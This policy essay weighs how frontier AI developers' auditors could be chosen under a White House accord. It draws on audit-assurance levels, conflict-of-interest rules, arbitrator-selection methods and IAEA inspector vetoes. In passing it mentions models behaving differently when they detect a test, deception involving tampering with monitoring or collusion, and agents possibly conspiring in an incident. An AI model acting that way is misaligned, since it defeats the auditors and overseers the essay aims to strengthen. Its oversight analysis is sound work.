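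Neither the White House statement nor the press reports about it named an auditor or explained how the companies would pick one. OpenAI already had four outside assessors, including METR, and the accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" is broad enough to include them.

Nothing published gives the task force a say in any of these choices. That fits the administration's attitude in September, when a White House official told Curi that the people running the companies "are not 12-year-olds". A government veto would have reassured some critics, but probably not those who had read the PBS News report on White House influence over the government's own evaluation centre.

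So each company nominates its auditor, pays it and can replace it, and nobody outside the company has a right to object. Under the four commitments, as Mascellino describes them, the auditor's reports go to the board committee, and no other recipient is named. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes that developers control the terms whether they invite an evaluator or pay one, and the accord does not change that.

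### Who counts as an independent auditor?

The clearest complaint about the accord's wording came from Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, an audit firm that assesses companies' cybersecurity and provides accredited AI assurance. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, wrote that the accord requires independent assessments without defining who is qualified to do them, what independence means, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality.

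Desai's examples are realistic. A firm might help design a developer's controls and later return to judge them, or it might agree to a narrow scope and issue a favourable report that customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial relationships before work starts, defined criteria, and outside review of the assessors' own work.

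Schellman would benefit from most of this, because established firms already have accreditation and quality reviews, while a small research group would have to build them. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, acknowledges the same interest, arguing that a credible market "protects auditors who do the work properly from being undercut". The gap is still real despite these interests, since nothing in the four commitments would clearly forbid a developer that wanted an easy audit from hiring its own former consultants.

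The fullest attempt to fill the gap is *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, and 47 co-authors published in January, eight months before the accord. Several of them have an interest in the outcome too, since they work for organisations that might do the audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions. But some of their proposals would burden such organisations, which counts in the authors' favour.

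### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* says that calling something an "audit" gives readers very little information about how thorough it was. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to state how much confidence an audit deserves. The paper describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What it could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
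| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with a few internal documents and interviews | Gaps between paperwork and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Several systems in more depth, records of decisions, staff from across the company | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model, process and decision | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring, or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
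| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The authors recommended the limited level as a minimum for all frontier developers and the moderate level as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They thought high assurance might be possible by early 2027 with enough investment. They intended very high assurance, which was not yet feasible, for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would assume that the other might cheat.

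An audit under the accord could be at any of these levels, from a three-week test of one model to years of access to all of a company's records. At the limited level, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it, which may satisfy a customer but not a critic who thinks the company lies.

*Frontier AI Auditing* requires someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at the high-assurance level, where auditors could expect to detect most concealment. Auditors hired by the companies under the accord therefore cannot reach that level, however good their staff and access are. The paper called for progress on other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, which is also the deadline for the six companies to hire theirs.

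Even an auditor whose fee is fixed in advance knows that it may lose the next contract if its report is harsh, and evidence from pollution auditing in India suggests that this risk matters a lot.

### Rules on shares, income and old jobs

*Frontier AI Auditing* sets different rules on share ownership for different roles. The lead auditor, who is responsible for the scope and conclusions of the whole audit, should own no direct stake in the company under review and should disclose any indirect one. Everyone else on the audit may own shares but must disclose them. The paper adopts this compromise because many people who understand frontier models own equity in the companies that build them, and a complete ban might leave too few qualified auditors.

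One weakness of the compromise is that a lead auditor could act as a front for a subcontractor who owns shares and does the real work. The paper acknowledges this and suggests requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. Another weakness is that the ban covers only the company under audit, so someone with a large stake in Anthropic could lead an audit of OpenAI, subject at most to disclosure. A stricter rule would treat a stake in a close competitor like a stake in the company itself.

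Former employees of a private company can't easily sell their shares at short notice. Anthropic has published a prospectus for a stock market listing, as Duball mentions, and a listing should eventually make selling easier for its former staff. It would also put Anthropic shares into ordinary index funds, so many more auditors would have small indirect holdings. Those holdings seem much less worrying than a former employee's stock, and disclosing them is probably enough.

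Income from clients is harder to regulate. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. With so few frontier developers, a specialist may be unable to stay below either figure. If a firm worked only for the accord's six signatories and earned the same from each, each would provide nearly 17% of its income. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that AI may need a higher threshold. A specialist could also take on other clients, such as smaller AI companies, but that would use up scarce staff.

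People who move between developers and auditors, in either direction, should first wait out a cooling-off period. Where a long wait would exclude too many experts, the proposal would let recent employees of a developer join an audit as subcontractors with a narrow technical task. Under such a rule, the Anthropic employee who joined METR could help interpret an Anthropic model but could not lead an audit of the company.

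Another proposal, which would have helped the Hugging Face investigators, is that auditors should assume the worst about anything a company refuses to show them without a good reason. Financial auditors do something similar when they qualify an opinion or decline to give one for lack of evidence. This requires no new law, because an auditor could write it into the contract. Withholding a document would also no longer be safer for the company than producing it.

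### AEF-1 and the problem of enforcement

*Frontier AI Auditing* describes AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. Under AEF-1, payment must not depend on the results, and evaluators must be free to choose their own methods and decide what counts as success or failure. They must also disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence. An assessment that meets the standard makes clear who did it, what it covered, and what limits the company placed on access and publication.

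Much of AEF-1 therefore relies on disclosure. This is useful because developers and evaluators usually negotiate confidential contracts, and some developers do not reveal who tested their models. But disclosure leaves readers to judge independence for themselves. It also depends on someone asking the right question, as shown by the evaluator who truthfully answered "No" while in talks about a job with Anthropic.

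Someone also has to check the answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The new body would be a non-profit whose standards the government approves, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Congress has not created one, but the six companies could voluntarily write the criteria into their contracts. They could work on this at the regular meetings they have agreed to hold to develop safety standards. Critics would be right to question audit rules written by the companies being audited, but if the rules were published, outsiders could at least see who had broken them.

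### Comparing the candidates

Accounting and security firms know how to test whether a company's controls work as described, which is close to what the accord requires. They are less experienced with models that may behave differently when they detect a test. Desai concedes that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. Some accountants are already looking for technical help. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and the AI Underwriting Company now offer a joint product that combines SOC 2, a standard examination of how a company protects its customers' data, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

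A million-dollar audit would add little to a large accounting firm's income. The bigger financial concern is the firm's other business with AI companies. PwC, for example, agreed in 2024 to resell OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes keeping audits strictly separate from consulting and similar work, which could disqualify a firm from auditing one developer but not another.

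Non-profit evaluators have the strongest record of finding misbehaviour in frontier models, but they have few staff and less experience of auditing a whole company. METR refuses fees from developers, so it would be one of the few candidates able to meet the payment rule for high assurance if it also gave up free use of the companies' models.

Defence contractors are used to handling secrets, and some already test AI systems. Eric Syphard, head of AI at Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations fail to measure how often models create software vulnerabilities or how much their responses vary with the prompt. He also has a service to sell, but both are worth measuring. Booz Allen gets nearly all its revenue from the US government, so its judgement is more exposed to pressure from Washington than from any AI company.

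Nobody seems to have asked the critics which of these they would accept. Their existing complaints suggest something like this:

| | Critics who think the companies reckless | Critics who think the risks exaggerated | Critics concerned with present harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting and security firms | Doubtful, for lack of expertise in deceptive models | Probably the easiest to accept | Open to them, if the scope covers harm to users |
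| Non-profit evaluators | Best on expertise, though some are too close to the companies | Hardest to accept, especially with ties to effective altruism | Depends on the group, since many concentrate on catastrophic risk |
| Defence contractors | Doubtful, because their clients want more powerful AI | Divided, since some fear government control | Probably the hardest to accept, because of military and surveillance work |

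Critics concerned with present harm may gain little whichever auditor a company hires. The risks named in the accord do not include discrimination, addiction or self-harm, so an auditor could do everything the accord requires without examining them. *Frontier AI Auditing* would cover some of these harms in a category for social effects such as addiction to AI. The auditors would still come from a narrow group. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that researchers who probe models without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats, and that people from poorer countries are under-represented among evaluators of AI's social effects.

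The candidates could also work together. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that large professional firms might form partnerships with specialist AI evaluators. If an accounting firm led the audit and METR tested the models, the arrangement would reassure both people who distrust METR and people who think accountants would miss the danger. But the lead auditor writes the conclusions, and it might leave a blunt finding from METR out of the final report without METR's supporters ever knowing. The companies could avoid this by hiring each evaluator separately, or by giving every subcontractor the right to publish a dissent.

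## How opposing parties choose arbitrators

Under the White House accord, each company will pick its own auditor, and its critics will have no say. Arbitration is based on the principle that neither side in a dispute should choose the judge alone. The two parties agree to let one or more private individuals settle their dispute, and usually neither can appeal just because it thinks the decision is wrong. Companies and governments have long accepted such decisions, some worth billions of dollars, from people their opponents helped choose.

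The comparison between arbitrators and AI safety arbiters has limits. An arbitrator decides between two parties who have usually agreed by contract or treaty to arbitrate, while a safety arbiter examines one company for the benefit of people who may never have dealt with it. But the selection problem is similar, and researchers have studied it in arbitration for decades.

### Each side names one

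Parties who run an arbitration themselves, without an institution to manage it, often use the rules of UNCITRAL (2021), the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law. Unless the parties agree to have a single arbitrator, there are three, and the process goes like this:

1. The party bringing the claim names an arbitrator and notifies the other party.
2. The other party has 30 days to name one of its own. If it fails to, the first party can ask an appointing authority, a neutral person or institution, to fill the place.
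3. The two arbitrators have 30 days to agree on a third, who presides. If they cannot agree, the appointing authority chooses.

A party that refuses to name an arbitrator loses its choice and the case proceeds anyway, but an AI developer that turns away an evaluator faces no comparable consequence.

Peinhardt and Miller (2026) point out in *Dissenting for career advancement* that the presiding arbitrator on a three-member panel determines the outcome if the other two are both partisans. One of three seats on a safety panel would therefore give critics little influence if the developer could choose the presiding arbitrator.

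The system also needs someone to break deadlocks. The parties can agree on an appointing authority in advance. If they cannot agree on one, UNCITRAL lets any of them ask the Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental body in The Hague, to designate one. They can ask for a replacement if the authority refuses to act or takes more than 30 days to appoint someone. An institution or authority makes the appointment in only about 25% of cases, according to Rogers (2023) in *Reconceptualizing the Party-Appointed Arbitrator and the Meaning of Impartiality*. The fallback probably influences the other cases too, because a party has a reason to settle for somebody tolerable if it knows a stranger will choose when talks fail.

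Anyone approached as a possible arbitrator must disclose whatever might raise justifiable doubts about their impartiality or independence, and this duty lasts until the case is over. Either party can challenge an arbitrator over such doubts within 15 days of learning the reason for them. A party can challenge an arbitrator it appointed only for reasons it discovered after the appointment. If the other party disagrees with the challenge and the arbitrator won't step down, the appointing authority decides whether to remove the arbitrator.

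METR applies a similar test to its own staff, but here an outsider applies it at an opponent's request. The continuing duty to disclose would also have made it clearer when OpenAI first approached Paul Christiano, because the Hugging Face investigator married to him would have had to report any approach during the inquiry.

### Striking names from a list

Under UNCITRAL's rules, an authority that has to choose a sole or presiding arbitrator normally sends both parties the same list of at least three names. Each party has 15 days to cross out anyone it objects to and number the rest in order of preference. The authority then appoints someone whom neither side crossed out, following the parties' preferences. If nobody is left, it uses its own discretion. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *UNCITRAL Arbitration Rules*, the Secretary-General generally follows this procedure too.

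These rules let a party strike any number of names from the list. If a party strikes them all, the authority will choose the arbitrator itself.

Many arbitration agencies use a stricter version, which economists call veto-rank. The list has an odd number of names, *n*. Each side strikes exactly (*n* − 1)/2 of them and ranks the rest. Of the candidates neither side struck, the one with the lowest combined rank gets the job, with ties broken by lot. The two sides can strike at most *n* − 1 names, so at least one always remains. A public employment commission in New Jersey used this method for disputes between unions and public employers, with seven names and three strikes each.

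Alternate striking, another method in labour arbitration, is simpler. The two sides take turns removing names from a list until one is left, and a coin toss decides who starts.

These steps need not take long. In *Timeline* (2021), a schedule for draft rules on international labour disputes, the list goes out about 21 days after a claim arrives and comes back a week later, and an arbitrator is in place by day 30. The White House gave the six companies 28 days to hire an auditor, which would have been enough time for a similar procedure if someone had had a list of qualified people ready.

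### A worked example

Suppose a developer and its critics have to choose a lead investigator from five candidates. The developer ranks them A, B, C, D, E, from best to worst. The critics rank them E, C, B, D, A. Each side strikes two names and ranks the other three.

If both sides are honest, the developer strikes D and E, and the critics strike D and A, which leaves B and C. The developer ranks B second and C third, and the critics rank them the other way around. Each candidate therefore has a combined rank of five, so a coin toss decides between them, and either would be a reasonable result.

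But both sides have used a strike on D, and one would have been enough. A developer that expects its critics to strike honestly can leave D for them to remove, and strike C and E instead. That leaves only B, so the developer gets its second choice for certain. The critics can do the same by striking A and B, which leaves C. If both sides try this at once, they eliminate everyone except D, whom they both rank fourth.

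| | Critics strike A and D (honest) | Critics strike A and B (tactical) |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer strikes D and E (honest)** | B or C, by coin toss | C |
| **Developer strikes C and E (tactical)** | B | D |

In game theory, this is a version of chicken. If one side is sure that the other will be tactical, it does best by being honest, because it then gets its third choice instead of its fourth. The table therefore has two stable results, B and C, and each side prefers a different one. If both hold out for the one they prefer, they get D.

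Alternate striking avoids the accident because each side can see what the other has done. Suppose the developer goes first and each side strikes the candidate it likes least. They strike E, A, D and B in that order, leaving C as the arbitrator. A developer that plans ahead can do better by striking C first, after which the critics can do no better than B. But seeing this requires working through all four moves, which people are often bad at.

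The economists Geoffroy de Clippel, Kfir Eliaz and Brian Knight proposed a two-move method they call shortlisting. One side names three of the five candidates, and the other side picks one of the three.

If the developer goes first, it cannot get A, because any shortlist that includes A also includes two people the critics prefer. It can get B by offering A, B and D, because the critics like B best of the three. If the critics go first, they offer C, D and E, and the developer picks C. In general, the side that goes first shortlists its favorite from the top half of the other side's ranking, including the middle candidate, and fills the remaining places from the bottom of that ranking.

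Going first is an advantage, but a coin toss can fairly decide who gets it. However, D is chosen only if someone makes a mistake or acts out of spite.

### Theory and experiment

De Clippel, Eliaz and Knight (2014) proved in *On the Selection of Arbitrators* that the problem in the example is general. They wanted a selection method to produce an efficient result, meaning that there is no other candidate whom both sides prefer, and to give each side someone it ranks no lower than the middle of its list. In the example, D fails both tests.

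No method in which the two sides answer simultaneously can guarantee both properties for every pair of rankings when the sides act strategically. Shortlisting can guarantee them, as long as the side that goes first correctly predicts how the other will choose.

The proof assumes that each side knows how the other ranks the candidates. This is reasonable for a union and an employer who have dealt with each other for years. An earlier analysis by David Bloom and Christopher Cavanagh found that being honest can be the best strategy for both sides when neither has any idea of the other's ranking. So veto-rank is probably safer with little-known candidates than with famous ones like METR, because most people who follow AI policy could guess who would strike it.

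De Clippel and his colleagues also tested the two methods on 158 undergraduates at New York University. Seventy used veto-rank and 88 used shortlisting. In each of 40 rounds, the computer matched students in new pairs, and each pair had to choose one of five options. Each option was worth between nothing and $1 to each student, and the options were worth different amounts to the two students. The researchers used four patterns of preferences, for ten rounds each.

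| Pattern of preferences | Honest answers under veto-rank | Bad results under veto-rank | Bad results under shortlisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely opposed | 50% | 27% | 18% |
| Opposed only on the top two options | 43% | 9% | 3% |
| Opposed on the top three, with the same second choice | 31% | 12% | 11% |
| Partly opposed, with different second choices | 26% | 21% | 10% |

A result counts as bad if it failed at least one of the two tests. Shortlisting did better in every pattern, and the difference was statistically significant in all but the third. In the fourth pattern, which is the most like the example above, shortlisting cut the rate of bad results by about half.

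Under veto-rank, experience reduced bad results only when preferences were completely opposed. Students who met that pattern late in the session got far fewer bad results than those who met it early. In the other three patterns, students who met them late did slightly worse. Lawyers who regularly strike names might therefore do no better than the students.

In the third pattern, both students had the same second choice, an obvious compromise. The student who went first could leave it off the shortlist and offer their own favourite alongside two options that were bad for both. Some of the students choosing from such a list picked a bad option, apparently to punish greed, even though this left them worse off too. Students rarely did this in the second pattern, where no compromise was available. A campaign group that has spent years fighting a developer might be at least as willing to retaliate,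 so the side going first would be wise to include a compromise if there is one.

How students play for a dollar a round is weak evidence of what companies would do, but de Clippel and colleagues also looked at New Jersey cases from 1985 to 1996. Unions and employers often struck the same people, so their preferences were not completely opposed, which is when tactics can backfire. The economists found 249 instances in which the same two arbitrators were on an employer's list in two different cases and neither had worked on a case in between. In about a third of them, the employer reversed its ranking of the two. Tactics would explain this, but so would gossip about the arbitrators or a difference between the cases.

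Bloom and Cavanagh's study of the same commission in 1980 found that employers ranked economists higher than unions did. The two sides could differ in this way without suspecting any economist of corruption, because a profession can suggest an outlook. In AI disputes, a background in machine learning, accounting or civil rights law would probably divide the parties in the same way.

### Whether appointees favour the side that chose them

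Striking and shortlisting are both ways to find one person whom the two sides can tolerate. When each side names its own arbitrator, it has a strong incentive to look for an ally. The clearest evidence of this comes from investment arbitration, in which foreign investors bring claims against governments.

Albert Jan van den Berg, a prominent arbitrator, reviewed about 150 published awards and decisions in such cases. In 34 of them, or 22%, an arbitrator appointed by one of the parties had written a separate opinion. Van den Berg (2015) reported in *Charles Brower's problem with 100 per cent* that the losing side had appointed every one of those arbitrators. If the opinions were unrelated to who appointed whom, the odds against this would be about 17 billion to one.

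The count does not show why this happens. Sergio Puig, a law professor, gives two possible explanations in Wolters Kluwer's *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*. One is a selection effect, in which each side finds someone who already agrees with it. The other is an affiliation effect, in which the appointment itself makes the arbitrator more sympathetic to that side, perhaps without the arbitrator noticing. The selection effect could produce van den Berg's figure even if every arbitrator decided sincerely.

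Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, tested whether arbitrators favor the party that appoints them. They gave 266 arbitration professionals a short description of an imaginary case and asked how the parties should divide the costs. They told some participants which party had appointed them and told others nothing about who had. Because the researchers assigned these roles at random, parties choosing sympathetic arbitrators could not explain any difference. Participants who were told which party had appointed them were roughly 20 percentage points more likely to make the other side pay.

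The effect is large, given that the client was imaginary and paid participants nothing. Critics reply that a short survey is very different from two or three years on a real case, and arbitrators have unusual freedom in dividing costs. The experiment also measured individuals, whereas on a real panel two opposite biases might cancel out and leave the decision to the chair.

Rogers has several objections to van den Berg's count of dissents. It included every separate opinion, even those that accepted the result and disputed only a detail. In one case, an arbitrator objected only to the quarterly compounding of interest. In Puig's similar count, only 65% of separate opinions by appointees clearly favoured the appointing side, and the rest were unclear. Rogers also points out that 78% of van den Berg's cases had no separate opinion at all. If appointees were simply partisans, she argues, the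 losing side's appointee would dissent almost every time.

Van den Berg answers that 22% is high compared with about 8% in ordinary commercial arbitration. Still, most appointees seem able to follow the evidence to a result their side dislikes. But a unanimous award may also result from bargaining, as when an appointee accepts defeat in return for lower damages, so unanimity doesn't prove neutrality.

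Newer and broader data show the same pattern as van den Berg's, but less strongly. Peinhardt and Miller followed 472 arbitrators in investment cases up to 2022 and found dissents in 14% of the cases. First dissents by investors' appointees favoured investors 70% of the time, and those by governments' appointees favoured governments 76% of the time. The difference from van den Berg's 100% may come from the choice of cases or from how the researchers classified the opinions.

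### Repeat players

Peinhardt and Miller mainly studied how a dissent affects an arbitrator's career. After a first dissent, an arbitrator's later appearances in investment cases were 28 percentage points more likely to be as a government's appointee, 11 points more likely to be as an investor's, and 17 points less likely to be as the presiding arbitrator. The researchers say these correlations may not be causal. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if parties see a dissent as a sign of a reliable ally, while people choosing a presiding arbitrator see it as a warning.

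The same small group of people appears repeatedly in investment arbitration, some as arbitrators in one case and lawyers or expert witnesses in the next. Rogers describes the worry that such people will favour whoever is likely to hire them in future, whether or not it is the same client. Gus Van Harten, a legal scholar, has suggested that arbitrators may favour investors as a class, because investors bring the cases.

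This problem would be worse in AI. Six or so developers would need arbiters year after year, whereas a group of critics might appoint an arbiter once and then lose its funding. An arbiter who wanted steady work would know that developers were more likely to provide it, even if none had promised to.

Publishing each arbiter's record would let critics see who always sides with developers, but records also affect how arbiters behave. *Does Information about Arbitrators' Win/Loss Ratios Improve Their Accuracy* (2013) examines how such information would change arbitrators' incentives as well as the parties' choices. One study that Peinhardt and Miller cite found that arbitrators tend to vote against their own reputations, perhaps to look more neutral. A safety arbiter who had criticised the last three developers might treat the fourth leniently for the same reason. Publishing the full reasoning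 behind each decision would be safer than publishing a score, because readers could judge whether the evidence supported the decision.

### The argument over party appointment

Jan Paulsson, another leading arbitrator, thinks letting each side name an arbitrator is a mistake. According to Mourre's (2010) summary in *Are unilateral appointments defensible*, Paulsson argues that the parties have no inherent right to do this and that nobody can expect a party to accept a decision from its opponent's arbitrator.

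In *Shall We Have an Adult Conversation About Legitimacy*, Paulsson (2017) proposed a fairly modest alternative in which both sides would have to agree on all three arbitrators, or an institution would appoint them. The parties could still return to naming one each, but only after a dispute had arisen, when they would know how bitter it would be.

Paulsson cited a Miami lawyer who had sat on his first investment arbitration panel, in a case involving Costa Rica. The lawyer wrote that he had worked hard to neutralise the effect of being one party's choice, and assumed that the other party's appointee had too. He still felt that the arrangement created an "uncomfortable aura of conflict", and that only the chairman was free of it. Experienced arbitrators may have stopped noticing the problem this newcomer described, but the public that would have to believe a safety panel would also be new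 to the process.

Charles Brower, a former judge on the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, and Charles Rosenberg wrote the best-known defence of party appointment, *The Death of the Two-Headed Nightingale*. It argues that arbitration will survive only if its users see it as legitimate, which depends partly on their right to choose arbitrators and on the arbitrators' right to dissent. Brower and Rosenberg accuse the critics of presuming bad faith. They attribute dissents to an outlook that arbitrators share with the parties who appoint them, which is a more favourable description of the selection effect. Brower has a personal interest in the matter, as Peinhardt and Miller credit him with ten dissents, twice as many as anyone else in their data.

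Surveys support Brower on what users want. In one that Rogers cites, 79% of respondents said that naming an arbitrator gives a party more confidence in the process, and only 7% had a lot of confidence in institutions' ability to make good appointments. Paulsson concedes that he has no answer when a party says it does not trust the institution. At present, most critics of AI companies could say this about almost any institution a developer might suggest.

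But the people surveyed were users of arbitration, and a safety arbiter also has to convince people outside the proceedings. Rogers faults defenders of party appointment for caring almost exclusively about what the parties think. She instead justifies the practice as a check on groupthink. Arbitrators who know and like one another may agree too quickly and overlook an obvious objection. An appointee with a duty to make sure the panel considers one side's case can act as a devil's advocate, and the other side's appointee provides a counterweight.

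This argument seems to suit AI better than it suits arbitration. Much of the suspicion of AI evaluators is about a shared outlook, which rules about money and shareholdings cannot remove. A panel member chosen by sceptics of AI risk could sit next to someone from METR and ask whether the agents in an incident conspired or just passed on messages. For that to work, the panel would have to let them disagree in public. Van den Berg wants party appointees in investment cases to stop publishing dissents for the time being, because dissents weaken the authority of an award. A safety report needs authority too, but readers who distrust half the panel will want to know where the two halves disagreed. The AI Evaluator Forum asked for this kind of open disagreement in its September letter.

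Puig favours blind appointment, which keeps the parties involved but can reduce the bias. The parties choose the arbitrators, who never learn which side chose them. CPR, a dispute-resolution institute, adopted a version that Paulsson praised. Blinding can reduce the affiliation effect but not the selection effect, and a reader of Puig's article pointed out that arbitrators may guess who appointed them once they hear the arguments. They would probably guess at once in a field as small as AI evaluation.

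Paulsson also suggests that each side let its opponent veto one or two of its nominees. Cynics expect each side to nominate someone outrageous first and then the person it wanted all along. Even so, vetoes would exclude the worst choices, and they require no institution.

### Who would choose for the critics?

All these methods assume two parties. When an accident has a victim, the second party may be obvious. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI and Hugging Face could each have named an investigator, and the two could have agreed on a third. But Hugging Face was presumably concerned mainly with its own systems, and most safety reviews have no victim. The critics are many, have no common organisation, and disagree about what is wrong.

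When several parties are on the same side of an arbitration, they must choose an arbitrator jointly. If they fail, the UNCITRAL rules let the appointing authority appoint the whole panel and cancel the choice that the other side has already made. This is fairer than letting a developer keep its appointee while its critics lose theirs, which would give it more reason to encourage quarrels among them. However, any group of critics that disliked the emerging choice could block it by refusing to agree.

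**A coalition** is the most direct answer. The forum's letter united different kinds of critics on conditions, but those critics have not had to agree on a candidate. Voting may not help them agree. Suppose one group ranks three candidates X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three groups prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so whoever wins, a majority would have preferred the same other candidate.

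The main groups of critics might find it easier to strike names separately than to choose together. With seven names, as in New Jersey, the developer could have three strikes and each of the three groups could have one. At least one candidate would survive, and each group could remove the person it found hardest to accept. But somebody would have to decide which organisations spoke for each group, and developers would be tempted to sponsor friendly ones. People who think the risks are exaggerated might also strike a candidate the developer wanted removed, which would in effect give the developer a fourth strike.

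**A public official** could choose on everyone's behalf and would be answerable to voters or a legislature, but might have other interests. In 1903, a panel of six settled the boundary between Alaska and Canada. The United States named three members, and Britain, which still controlled Canada's foreign affairs, named two Canadians and its own Lord Chief Justice. The American members were openly partisan, and one was serving in President Roosevelt's cabinet. The Lord Chief Justice sided with the Americans on the main points, and the two Canadians refused to sign the decision. Critics of AI companies could be in Canada's position if a government that wanted a strong AI industry chose for them. Those who fear government control of AI would object even to an official without that motive.

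**A lottery** could pick the arbiter from a pool of qualified people, as an experiment on pollution auditors in India did, or it could pick which group of critics gets to choose. A lottery treats every group alike, and nobody can sway it by lobbying. But a group that won the right to choose might pick the most extreme candidate available, since it could not expect to win again soon. Drawing the arbiter from a pool avoids this, though the parties would then argue over who belongs in the pool. A lottery would work best as the last step, to choose among the candidates nobody has struck.

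An appointing authority would be the most practical way to draw up the list and to step in when the critics cannot agree. It would not need to know much about AI if it could take advice, but developers and critics would both have to trust it more than they trust each other. No institution in AI has that standing yet. In arbitration, parties can get around this problem by letting the Secretary-General in The Hague, whom neither of them controls, name the authority. A developer and a group of critics could write the same arrangement into an agreement without waiting for a law, if the developer was willing to sign it.

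## How nuclear inspectors are appointed and refused

AI companies and their critics have no institution that both trust to choose an arbiter. Governments had a similar problem with nuclear technology, and in 1957 they founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not use civilian nuclear material to make them. A government cannot choose the inspectors who visit its plants, but it can refuse any individual inspector. Iran has used this right against some of the agency's most experienced inspectors, and since June 2025 it has kept the agency out of its most important sites.

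### Hiring, approval and designation

Inspectors for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) are its own employees. In June 1961, its Board of Governors, which now has 35 member countries, settled how to appoint them. According to the IAEA's *The Agency's Inspectorate* (1961), the director general recommends candidates, the Board approves them, and the director general then hires them.

Board approval does not let an inspector into any particular country. That takes a separate step called designation. The model agreement for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), sets out how it works:

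1. The director general writes to the government with the inspector's name, qualifications, nationality and grade.
2. The government has 30 days to say whether it accepts the inspector.
3. If it does, the director general may designate the inspector for that country, and the government issues a visa.
4. Before each announced visit, the agency tells the government which inspectors are coming. It gives at least 24 hours' notice for routine visits to plants with the most sensitive material and a week for the rest.

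The government can object at the second step or any time afterwards, and the model agreement does not require it to give a reason. The agency must then propose somebody else. A rejected inspector keeps their job and can work in other countries. An AI evaluator has only a handful of developers to evaluate, so a refusal by one of them harms it much more.

Under these rules, a government that never answers has in effect refused. The Model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that the Board approved in 1997, instead treats silence as consent (Article 11, in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2026).

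| | Model agreement | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Time to object to a new inspector | 30 days | Three months |
| If the government does not reply | No designation | The inspector counts as designated |
| Visa | "As quickly as possible" | Within a month, for repeated visits, valid for at least a year |
| Objecting later | At any time | At any time |

Without the visa deadline, a government could accept an inspector and then not process the visa application. Iran stopped applying its protocol in February 2021, so it can use the older, looser rules.

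If a government's repeated refusals of inspectors would impede inspections, the director general can refer the matter to the Board for "appropriate action". The agreement does not specify how many refusals are too many. The Board can call on the government to act without delay. If the Board finds that the agency can no longer verify that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use, it can report the country to the UN Security Council.

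Most other disputes about the agreement can go to three arbitrators chosen in the usual way, and the president of the International Court of Justice fills any vacancy. But a government cannot take the Board's finding about verification to arbitration, which removes one way of delaying the consequences.

Those consequences may still be mild. *Case Study*, Von Knebel's history of nuclear safeguards written to draw lessons for AI, describes the agency's own powers against rule-breakers as merely symbolic. Sanctions have to come from elsewhere, usually the Security Council, where politics may decide the outcome.

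### Why governments wanted a veto

The agency's founders did not plan to give governments a veto over inspectors. The statute, reprinted in English in Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), East Germany's law gazette, says the agency designates inspectors "after consultation with the State", a weaker requirement than consent. By 1961 the Board had given governments a right to object.

VCDNP's *A Negotiating History of the Composition of the IAEA Board of Governors* (2026) describes how an earlier UN commission debated for six years, with almost no result, how much access inspectors would have and what they could measure. Governments worried that an inspector might spy for a rival country or pick up industrial secrets. West Germany and Japan, which had large civilian nuclear industries, pressed the concern about industrial secrets when countries negotiated the model agreement in 1970 and 1971.

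The veto was one of several concessions to these fears. Inspectors may not operate a plant's equipment, and government representatives may accompany them as long as this causes no delay. The agency must keep routine inspections to the minimum needed. It may publish what it learns about a country only in summaries that both the Board and the country approve. In return, governments accepted that they could not refuse inspection itself.

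### Iran and the removal of experienced inspectors

Iran had rejected inspectors before. In 2007 it barred 38 of them after the Security Council imposed sanctions. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA appoints new head of inspections*, Iran objected in 2010 to two inspectors who had recently worked there, and Yukiya Amano, then director general, told the Board he had learned of this "with great regret".

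The refusals in September 2023 did more damage. Iran withdrew the designations of several inspectors on 16 September, soon after removing another. Grossi (2023), in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, wrote that these inspectors had unique knowledge of enrichment technology, and that Iran had now removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country. A diplomat quoted by Dawn (2023) said those removed included everyone French or German on the team, which already had no Americans or Britons.

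Iran's foreign ministry described the exclusion of the inspectors as retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). On that account, Iran had no complaint about the inspectors' conduct and was punishing their governments, even though the inspectors did not work for those governments. The exclusion also removed some of the people most likely to notice something wrong at an enrichment plant.

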